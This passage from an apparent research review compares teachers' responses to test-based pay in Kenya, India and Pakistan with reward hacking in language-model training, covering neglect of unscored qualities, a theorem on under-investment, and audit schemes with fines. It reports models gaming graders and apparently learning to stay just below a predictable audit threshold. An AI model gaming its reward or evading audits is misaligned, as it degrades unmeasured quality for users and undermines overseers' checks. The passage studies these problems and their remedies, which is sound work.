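Teachers in this part of Kenya missed about one school day in five, and Glewwe and colleagues found that the prizes did not change this. Trained observers also saw no clear change in how teachers taught. Three-quarters of the teachers in the program said they had set more homework because of it, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils in the other schools. A year after the prizes ended, the advantage on the prize formula had shrunk to 0.03.

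This is good evidence that teachers chose the easiest ways to win, but it is less conclusive about learning. The estimate from the charity's exam is imprecise enough that the true gain could be about 0.1 standard deviations, and the difference between the results on the two exams isn't statistically significant. Nothing that Glewwe and colleagues measured clearly got worse, so the qualities outside the formula seem to have stayed the same. Teachers were already missing a fifth of their working days, so they had plenty of time to add exam preparation without giving anything up.

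### Bonuses in India that helped other subjects

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, ran a larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and found a much more favorable result. They randomly selected 300 rural government primary schools. In 100 of them, each teacher could earn a bonus based on how much their own pupils improved in mathematics and language. In another 100, all the teachers shared a bonus based on how much the whole school improved. The rest received no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of annual salary.

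After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, for which nobody received a bonus. The tests included questions that put a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form, to distinguish understanding from memorization. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains on both these and the routine questions.

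The size of the reward is unlikely to explain why India and Kenya differed. The average Indian bonus was about 36% of a month's salary, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes, though only about half of the Kenyan schools won one. How teachers earned the reward may matter more. An Indian teacher got 500 rupees for every percentage point by which pupils' average score improved beyond a small threshold, so each further gain raised the bonus, whereas a Kenyan teacher had to be in one of the top schools to get a prize. The Kenyan prizes also went to whole schools, and in India shared bonuses did less well than individual ones by the end of the second year (0.15 compared with 0.28). But even the shared bonuses in India showed no sign of harm, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

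The researchers tried to prevent shortcuts. The bonus depended on the average improvement of all pupils, so a teacher gained nothing by concentrating on the few close to a pass mark. Pupils who took the first test but missed the last one lowered the average. Teams from outside the school ran the tests, checked each child's identity and marked the papers elsewhere the same day.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman also give two reasons, based on the multitask model, why India was a favorable place to try teacher bonuses. The first is that teachers had room to work harder. An earlier study had found that on a typical day 25% of Indian teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. When people are doing so little, the benefit of the extra effort a bonus produces can outweigh the harm from distorting how they direct their effort. In the trial, teachers who received bonuses didn't come to school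 more often, but they taught more when they were there. The second reason is that Indian schooling revolves around exams, so good teaching and teaching for a test may be nearly the same thing.

Slack alone can't be enough, because Kenyan teachers also had it and used it for exam preparation. The overlap between good teaching and exam preparation is probably more important, but it is hard to test and limits how far the Indian result applies elsewhere.

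The gains in science also have more than one possible explanation. One teacher usually teaches a class every subject, so a teacher who prepares more carefully for mathematics may do the same for science, which would mean a negative γ. But children who read better will also learn more from an unchanged science lesson, so scores in this unrewarded subject could rise without any extra effort from the teacher. Glewwe and colleagues also raise the possibility that pupils had become better at taking tests and carried that skill into other subjects, since some of the questions were multiple choice. The gains on unfamiliar questions make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

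### Test scores or a principal's judgment

If pay for test scores narrows what teachers do, a school could instead let the principal decide who deserves a raise. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, compared the two methods in a chain of private schools in Pakistan. They randomly assigned 234 schools to one of three arrangements. In the first, every teacher got a 5% raise. In the other two, teachers got raises of 0% to 10% depending on their rank within their school. One ranked teachers by their pupils' progress on tests, and the other by the rating of a manager, usually the principal or vice-principal. The distribution of raises was identical under both rankings, so the comparison isolates the effect of what the school rewarded.

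Test scores rose by the same amount, about 0.09 standard deviations, whether schools ranked teachers for raises by test progress or had managers rank them. In the first group, the test helped determine raises, so it wasn't an independent check. But pupils did at least as well on questions borrowed from international tests and on material from earlier grades, which teachers had little reason to rehearse. The equal gain in the second group is more surprising, because those teachers weren't working for a test result unless their manager asked for one.

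Andrabi and Brown recorded 6,800 hours of lessons and found that the methods affected classrooms differently. In a 20-minute stretch, teachers on the flat raise spent an average of 0.14 minutes on test preparation. Teachers ranked by test scores spent 0.76 minutes, about five times as much but still less than 4% of the time. They also lectured more, raised their voices more and used more punishment, although their overall rating for teaching quality was only 0.07 points lower on a seven-point scale. Teachers rated by managers showed no such decline, and they came to work six more days in the year than teachers on the flat raise, who came on 145 days.

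Pupils also answered questions about their love of learning, ethical behavior, curiosity, outlook on the world and feelings about their school. Pupils of teachers ranked by test scores had a combined score 0.05 standard deviations below that of pupils whose teachers were rated by managers. The difference came mainly from answers about love of learning and wanting to change schools.

Andrabi and Brown present this as the first evidence that pay for test scores harms children in other ways, but their data support a weaker claim. Neither group's combined score differed significantly from that of pupils whose teachers got the flat raise, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two groups is harm from test-based pay and how much is benefit from the managers' ratings. That difference is also small, and its statistical significance is borderline.

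Another comparison in the trial supports the idea that teachers drop work that doesn't count toward their pay. Before anyone knew which arrangement each school would get, managers wrote down goals for each teacher. Some focused mostly on test scores, others on professional development or administrative work. In schools where the manager's rating later determined the raise, a stronger emphasis on test scores was associated with higher scores but worse results on the pupils' questionnaire. The same goals had no such effect in schools where no money depended on them. So rating by a manager who wants only test scores can narrow teachers' work just as a formula can.

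### Factories, restaurants and care homes

Firms have paid for measured output for much longer than schools have, and some of the evidence comes from how they choose to pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manufacturers seldom use piece rates (pay for each item a worker makes), and that those who do often inspect quality carefully. They also cite research on the American electronics industry, where some firms employed their own salespeople on modest commissions and others used independent agents who earned their living from commissions. The best predictor of a firm's choice was how hard it was to measure one person's sales, with firms tending to employ their own staff where measurement was difficult.

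Fast-food chains provide a neater comparison, because their company-owned and franchised restaurants are otherwise almost identical. A franchisee pays the chain at most 10% of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that franchisees who let a restaurant run down to boost this year's sales lose money when they sell it, whereas a hired manager would lose nothing, so the chain can safely give strong sales incentives to franchisees but not to hired managers.

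These patterns show that employers behave as if they expected neglect, but not how much of it would occur. They could also have other explanations, such as a hired manager's wish for a steady income. Experiments measure neglect more directly. Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka (2018) introduced an output bonus in Chinese factories and found that workers produced more items but quality fell. The effect was stronger among workers who normally earned a flat wage than among those on piece rates, which makes sense because the latter already had a reason to put quantity first.

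Public reporting can act like a bonus, since customers respond to what they can see. Lu (2012) studied American nursing homes after the government began publishing their results on certain measures of care. The homes improved on the published measures but got worse on unpublished ones, and residents were in no position to notice the decline early or to move.

In experiments by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues (2015), temporary workers did not do lower-quality work when they were paid a piece rate. The researchers suggest that the workers didn't know how closely the employer could check their work, and took the offer of a piece rate as a sign that the employer was confident of catching bad work. If this is right, workers should become less careful once they discover that nobody is checking, but that may take longer than a temporary job lasts.

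### How often neglect appears and what prevents it

The table compares the studies of schools. Gains are in standard deviations.

| Study | Gain on what earned the reward | Result on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, Texas, fourth-grade reading | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 on the national test |
| Jacob, Chicago | 0.35 in mathematics, 0.25 in reading | No jump on the state's test |
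| Glewwe and colleagues, Kenya, second year | 0.14 on the district's exams | −0.02 on the charity's exam |
| Muralidharan and Sundararaman, India, second year | 0.27 in mathematics, 0.17 in language | Gains in science and social studies |
| Andrabi and Brown, Pakistan, raises based on test scores | 0.09 | No significant change in pupils' attitudes compared with a flat raise |

Neglect is common if it includes cases where the unrewarded measure stayed flat or improved less than the rewarded one. In Texas, Chicago, Kentucky and Kenya, the gain was much smaller on the measure that didn't count. It was roughly a quarter to a half of the rewarded gain in the better cases, and zero in the worse ones. Outright decline is much rarer in schools, and none of these studies establishes that children knew less of anything because their teachers had an incentive to raise test scores. The clearer cases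 of decline come from factories and nursing homes.

We should be careful about using these studies to estimate how often incentives cause neglect. Researchers tend to study places where they already suspect a problem, as Klein and colleagues did after noticing odd results in a few schools. Incentives can also have no effect. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two US trials, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay did not affect what students learned. A bonus that changes nothing causes no neglect, so counting harmful and harmless incentives would make weak ones look like successes.

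Whether the unmeasured parts of a job get worse or stay the same probably depends on how busy people already are. A worker on a production line can make more items only by spending less time on each one, but a teacher who is absent one day in five can add an hour of exam practice and still teach everything else as before. If so, test-based bonuses should do more damage where teachers already work hard. The Pakistani results fit this loosely, since teachers there changed how they taught in ways that may have made school less pleasant, and test-based raises didn't improve their attendance. But the Pakistani schools also differed from the others in wealth, the kind of raise and what the researchers measured, so one trial can't settle the question.

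Unrewarded work can also improve, as it did in India. This seems more likely when the rewarded task is hard to do well without doing the rest of the job, and when shortcuts to a high score earn nothing. For example, a child has to understand mathematics to answer an unfamiliar question about it. The Kenyan charity blocked one shortcut, keeping weak pupils at home, but this made it worthwhile simply to sign up more pupils. Its exams also rewarded a habit of guessing. No trial has varied these features while keeping everything else the same, so we don't know how much each contributes. An experiment could pay two groups of teachers for results in the same subjects, one on predictable multiple-choice questions and the other on questions in changing formats, and then give both groups' pupils an additional test with no payment attached.

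Where no good measure exists, Holmstrom and Milgrom advise employers to pay a fixed wage, or to divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Employers can also tie pay to a manager's judgment, which in Pakistan raised test scores as much as a formula did, without the extra drilling. The benefit depends on the manager, though, and Andrabi and Brown couldn't detect any gain for pupils over a flat raise when the manager was among the least effective fifth.

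## How closely trained models resemble people who teach to the test

When a developer rewards a language model for a score, or a school rewards a teacher for one, the score usually rises by more than an independent measure of the same work. The two cases can be roughly compared using the capture index from the rent-seeking study, which is the share of a rewarded gain that doesn't show up on an audit measure. For the models that Wang and colleagues trained, the index ended between 0.41 and 0.66. For fourth-grade reading gains on Texas's state test, with the national test as the audit measure, it lies between 0.52 and 0.73. In Kenya it was slightly above 1, because Glewwe and colleagues found no gain on the exam that carried no reward.

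We shouldn't infer much from the similarity between the Texas figures and the models'. A standard deviation among pupils measures something different from a standard deviation among a model's answers, and part of the Texas gap arose because the two tests covered different material. The Kenyan estimate is also imprecise. If the true gain on the other exam was 0.1, the index would be about 0.3.

Models and teachers differ more in how far an unrewarded quality can fall. None of the school studies established that children knew less of anything because of a bonus. But test-only training nearly eliminated safe database programs, and one Llama model almost stopped giving correct answers to factual questions. Workers in factories and nursing homes also did worse on what nobody measured, so decline isn't unique to models. But a long training run can remove a habit almost completely, whereas a teacher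 who adds exam practice usually keeps most of the old lessons.

Unrewarded work can also improve, both in teaching and in model training. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains in science and social studies when Indian teachers earned bonuses for mathematics and language, and models rewarded only for right answers in mathematics came to reason more soundly. The unrewarded quality was probably related to the rewarded one in each case.

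### How teachers and models find easy points

A teacher usually knows what the test looks like before teaching to it. The Kenyan teachers already knew how to prepare pupils for the district's exams, so they could hold more preparation sessions as soon as they had a prize to win. They could also copy a trick from another school without first trying it themselves.

A model can adapt to a grader without knowing anything about it, because the model produces many answers and training reinforces whichever ones score well. DeepSeek's run graded about 5.3 million answers, while the Kenyan teachers had two annual exams to learn from. Such a search can find weaknesses in a grader that no person had noticed, but only if the model happens to produce answers that exploit them. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that went with high reward could not spread if none of the possible responses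 had it. A capable model may also work out how its answers will be graded and deliberately try a shortcut, which would make it more like the teachers.

The effects also last longer in models. In Kenya, the gains disappeared after the prizes ended, but a model keeps its learned habits after the grader is removed, because training changed its parameters.

### What protects unpaid quality

In the multitask model, a teacher does some unpaid work because they value it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use an example to describe other reasons people take care of things their contract leaves out. A worker is paid a fixed sum for each box they carry across a room, and there is a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could lose them money, damage their reputation or make them feel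 guilty. A robot whose reward depends only on the boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

Today's language models fall between the worker and the robot. They learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they start reinforcement learning with many of the habits that a contract leaves out. But those habits have no separate motive behind them, so training will weaken any habit when breaking it is associated with higher reward.

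Reinforcement learning does tend to preserve a model's other abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, at similar performance on a new task, it preserved earlier abilities much better than fine-tuning on examples. A task usually has many solutions, and reinforcement learning tends toward ones close to the starting model, while fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. In its simplified simulations, fine-tuning could forget less if the starting model's outputs formed a single cluster, but reinforcement learning forgot less if they formed several, which is probably closer to how language models behave. Both results concern a model's abilities on other tasks, so they offer less reassurance about an unscored quality of the task it is training on.

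Developers penalize a model for drifting from its starting version, and this seems to limit how far quality falls. In an exploratory run with a weak penalty, Wang and colleagues found that the gold reward, their stand-in for true quality, ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak. With two stronger penalties, the drop was at most 0.007. They ran each setting only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

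### Effort costs and covariances

The results are similar, but the economic explanation for why teachers teach to the test doesn't apply to models. Teachers have limited hours and get tired, so work on one task can make another harder. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call such tasks substitutes, while tasks that make each other easier are called complements. In the multitask model, γ is positive for substitutes and negative for complements.

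A language model gives up nothing to write a clear variable name instead of an obscure one, and yet training can still make its code less clear. We can see why by comparing how untested effort e₂ responds to a bonus a with how an unmeasured quality q responds to the strength of training s:

de₂/da = −γ / (1 − γ²)

d/ds Eₛ[q] = Covₛ(q, R)

In each case, the direction of the change depends on the sign of one quantity. Untested effort falls if γ is positive, and an unmeasured quality falls if its covariance with the reward R is negative. But γ describes the worker's costs, while the covariance depends on which of the model's current outputs score well on the current tasks.

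In the experiment with suggested answers, Soubki and colleagues changed the covariance but not the effort required, since following a suggestion took the same work however often the suggestions were right. Effort played no part at all in the simulation, whose "model" was just a table of probabilities for 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. Each response had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward, and some responses also had an irrelevant trait. Training still made the trait more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it tended to accompany low quality.

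The covariance can also change during training, whereas γ is fixed in the multitask model. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on school mathematics. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. These changes levelled off after three to five steps, but accuracy kept rising.

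#### A model with limited hours

A token limit can constrain a model much as limited hours constrain a teacher. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) has a model solve three problems in a single response of at most 5,120 tokens. If the model uses too many tokens on the first problem, it may run out before answering the third and get no reward for it.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calculates how much reward is lost to wasted tokens. The reward is the share of problems answered correctly. Suppose a concise response finishes all three problems, a wordy one finishes only two, and they do equally well on those two. If the third answer has a 60% chance of being right, the concise response's average reward is 0.6/3 = 0.2 higher.

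Extra tokens within the limit lower the reward only when they leave too little room for an answer. If full explanations use up that room, they will be associated with lower reward, and training will make them rarer. A tight token limit can therefore create a negative covariance between full explanations and reward, as a length penalty does between expressions of doubt and reward. Such a covariance can also have other causes, so training can lead to neglect even without a token limit.

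### The case for a close match

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a developer's reward, like an employer's contract, can't cover every situation, because people can't foresee everything and some of what they value is too hard to verify. They apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice about teachers to AI. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but would find it hard to reward it for helping traffic flow by making room for other drivers. The developer may therefore do better to reward speed less strongly, or to leave some easily measured outcomes out of the reward.

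They also note that a worker has interests of their own before signing a contract, whereas an AI's designer chooses its goal. In their view, a conflict still arises whenever the reward differs from what people want. This analogy is a good reason to expect neglect, but it doesn't establish how training produces it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this concern in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a robot improves the attributes named in its objective, and limited resources force trade-offs with the others. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below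 zero, the best choice sets each at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the strongest claim. They conclude that any AI agent optimised against a grader will put too little effort into the qualities the grader doesn't score, whatever the training method. They assume that work has several qualities, that the grader scores only some of them, that the agent responds to the grader, and that it divides a fixed budget of effort B among the qualities. Effort eᵢ on quality i produces an amount gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of these amounts, with effective weights of

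λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored quality, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored one.

Here wᵢ is how much users value the quality and rᵢ is how strongly the grader rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent's behavior follows the grader rather than what users value.

Suppose users value two qualities equally, with w = 1 for each, and the grader scores only one, with r = 1. If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. If effort e produces 2√e of either quality and the agent has 10 units of effort to divide, it puts 8 into the scored quality and 2 into the unscored one, although users would be best off with 5 in each.

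The general proof is by contradiction. Unscored qualities have the lowest effective weights relative to their value to users. If the agent put more effort into one of them than the best allocation does, it would have to put more into every other quality too. That would exceed the budget, because the best allocation already uses all of it.

### When the proof fails

That last step fails if the budget isn't binding. Suppose each quality in the example stops improving after 4 units of effort. An agent with a budget of 10 can then maximize both and have 2 units left over, even though one weight is half the other. Wang and Huang rule this out by assuming that more effort always improves every quality. A separate penalty for each unit of effort would bring back the shortfall without a shared budget, but only because the formula has already reduced the unscored quality's weight by a factor of 1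 − λ.

Some qualities of work compete for a model's limited tokens more than others. Checking a change against a large project takes many tokens and may well leave fewer for writing it. But a safe database command is about as long as an unsafe one, so a shortage of tokens is unlikely to explain why test-only training nearly eliminated the safe ones. The theorem's conclusion held in that case, but probably not for the reason given in its proof.

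The conclusion can also fail when qualities improve together. Suppose each unit of effort on the scored quality also counts as half a unit on the unscored one. In the example, users would then be best off if the agent put all 10 units into the scored quality, which it does. The unscored quality still gets the equivalent of 5 units. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such links weaken the distortion, but say that under-investment persists unless the links are perfect. In this example, under-investment disappears even though the link is imperfect.

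Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem compares the trained agent with an ideal allocation, not with the same agent before training. Suppose an untrained agent splits 4 units of effort evenly between a scored and an unscored quality. Training raises its budget to 20 units, and it now spends 16 on the scored quality and 4 on the unscored one. Effort on the unscored quality has doubled from 2 units to 4, although users would prefer 10.

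Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because developers have to check how the tools work together. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the evaluation effort isn't enough. A single test of the finished work might check many pairs at once, but they respond that a single score gives an agent only one direction to improve in. By the covariance rule, though, training on one score can improve many qualities together if they all correlate positively with it. Wang and Huang predict that the same model will neglect more when it has more tools. This is easy to test, and we would learn more from the result than from the theorem.

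### Weaker rewards, more measures and human judgment

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy for neglect is to pay less for the measured task, or nothing. Developers do something similar when they strengthen the penalty for drift or stop training early, but this can reduce the reward the model earns. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that for any limit on how far a model may drift from human language, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. A fixed wage has no useful equivalent, because a model learns nothing from group-relative training when every output earns the same reward.

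A developer can score more of what users value instead of weakening the reward. This worked when researchers added rewards for honest confidence, safe code and useful tests. But a fix for one shortcut can open another, as the Kenyan penalty for absent pupils and the length penalty for models did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend updating the objective regularly to target whatever people currently value most. They prove that this can keep improving the outcome if the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond.

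An additional grader helps only if it can detect something the existing one misses. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model with the lower of the scores from two proxies, which came from different model families. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for training with a single proxy. Answers also grew to 728 tokens. Neither proxy could check facts, so combining them did not fix that weakness.

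Human judgment worked better in Andrabi and Brown's trial, where managers rated teachers, than in the study by Wen and colleagues, who trained models to satisfy human readers. Time may explain much of the difference, since a principal can watch a teacher for a year, while the readers had three minutes for each answer. Training also requires judgments on so many outputs that developers usually replace people with a reward model that imitates them.

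### Audits

Another option is to check some of the work more thoroughly, without saying which. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares exams with speed traps and tax audits. Teachers who know which questions will come up can ignore everything else. Keeping the questions secret makes them cover more material, but when learning is hard, pupils may give up because the reward for learning any one thing is too small. Lazear concludes that predictable high-stakes tests are suitable when learning and monitoring are very difficult, but not when both are easy.

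Wang and colleagues tested audits on a small Qwen model. Most answers received the usual proxy reward, but each had a probability p of being audited. An audited answer received the gold reward instead, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The fine was F times the excess.

Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1. The proxy overrates the answer by 1.5, which is 0.5 over the tolerance. If F is 5, the answer receives 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 when audited. If F is 50, it receives 0.5 − 25 = −24.5. The average fine is 0.5 whether 20% of answers face the smaller fine or 2% face the larger one. A classic economic theory of deterrence predicts that the two policies will work equally well.

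Wang and colleagues could no longer use the gold reward as an audit measure because the model was now trained on it. They used two judge models from another family instead. The table shows how often the judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Audit policy | Share of answers audited | Size of fine (F) | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 66.6% |
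| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | none | 68.0% |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | none | 75.7% |

When the expected fine was the same, frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. A tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the preference rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, so the evidence that very rare audits do badly is stronger than the evidence that 20% is better than 5%.

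Wang and colleagues suggest that large fines made training erratic because a few heavily fined answers dominated each update. Rare audits may also miss a habit for a long time. Each training step produced 512 answers, so a 2% audit rate checked about 10 of them and a 20% rate about 102. A person may avoid cheating after hearing about a large fine, but this model could learn only from fines on its own answers.

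More frequent audits also replace the proxy reward with the gold reward more often, which could help even without fines. At the 5% rate, audits raised the preference rate by 1.4 points without fines and by 4.3 points with them, so the fines seem to account for most of the gain. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison at 20%, where the extra gold rewards would matter more.

#### Staying just below the threshold

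In other runs, an answer was audited whenever the main proxy's score exceeded a second proxy's by more than a fixed margin. These runs reached a preference rate of 73.1%, but the share of answers audited rose from a planned 5% to 8.2% as the model changed. Per audit, targeting was about as effective as random selection.

A fixed margin is predictable, like a familiar exam. An answer just below the margin keeps its full proxy reward, while one just above it may receive a penalty, so training can push answers to just below the margin even if the model has no information about it. Economists look for a similar pattern in tax returns, where reported incomes cluster near points at which the tax rules change.

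Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers than expected in the band just below the margin, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. This is a first sign that a model can learn to stay below a predictable threshold, but the difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points. Any avoidance was also limited, since the audit rate went up.

### Remedies tried on both people and models

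Researchers have tried versions of the first three remedies in the table on both people and models, though never in matched experiments.

| Remedy | Result with people | Result with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker rewards | Teachers on flat raises in Pakistan drilled less, but their pupils' scores were lower | Stronger drift penalties went with a smaller late fall in quality |
| More measures | Kenya's penalty for absence raised exam attendance, with no clear gain in learning | Rewards for honest confidence, safe code and useful tests improved each of these |
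| Human judgment | Managers' ratings raised scores without the extra drilling | Training on hurried judgments raised approval but barely changed accuracy |
| Random audits with fines | Not tested in the school trials | Frequent mild audits beat rare severe ones |

Schools have some experience with checking for cheating. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* describes a statistical method that Jacob and Levitt developed to find classrooms where staff had altered pupils' answers, and reports their advice that test-based programs adopt safeguards. But a teacher can neglect science or essay writing without altering any answers. A school system could test the audit result on people by offering every teacher the same bonus for mathematics scores and making part of it depend on unannounced checks of other subjects. Some schools would have frequent checks with small penalties, and others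 would have rare checks with large ones.
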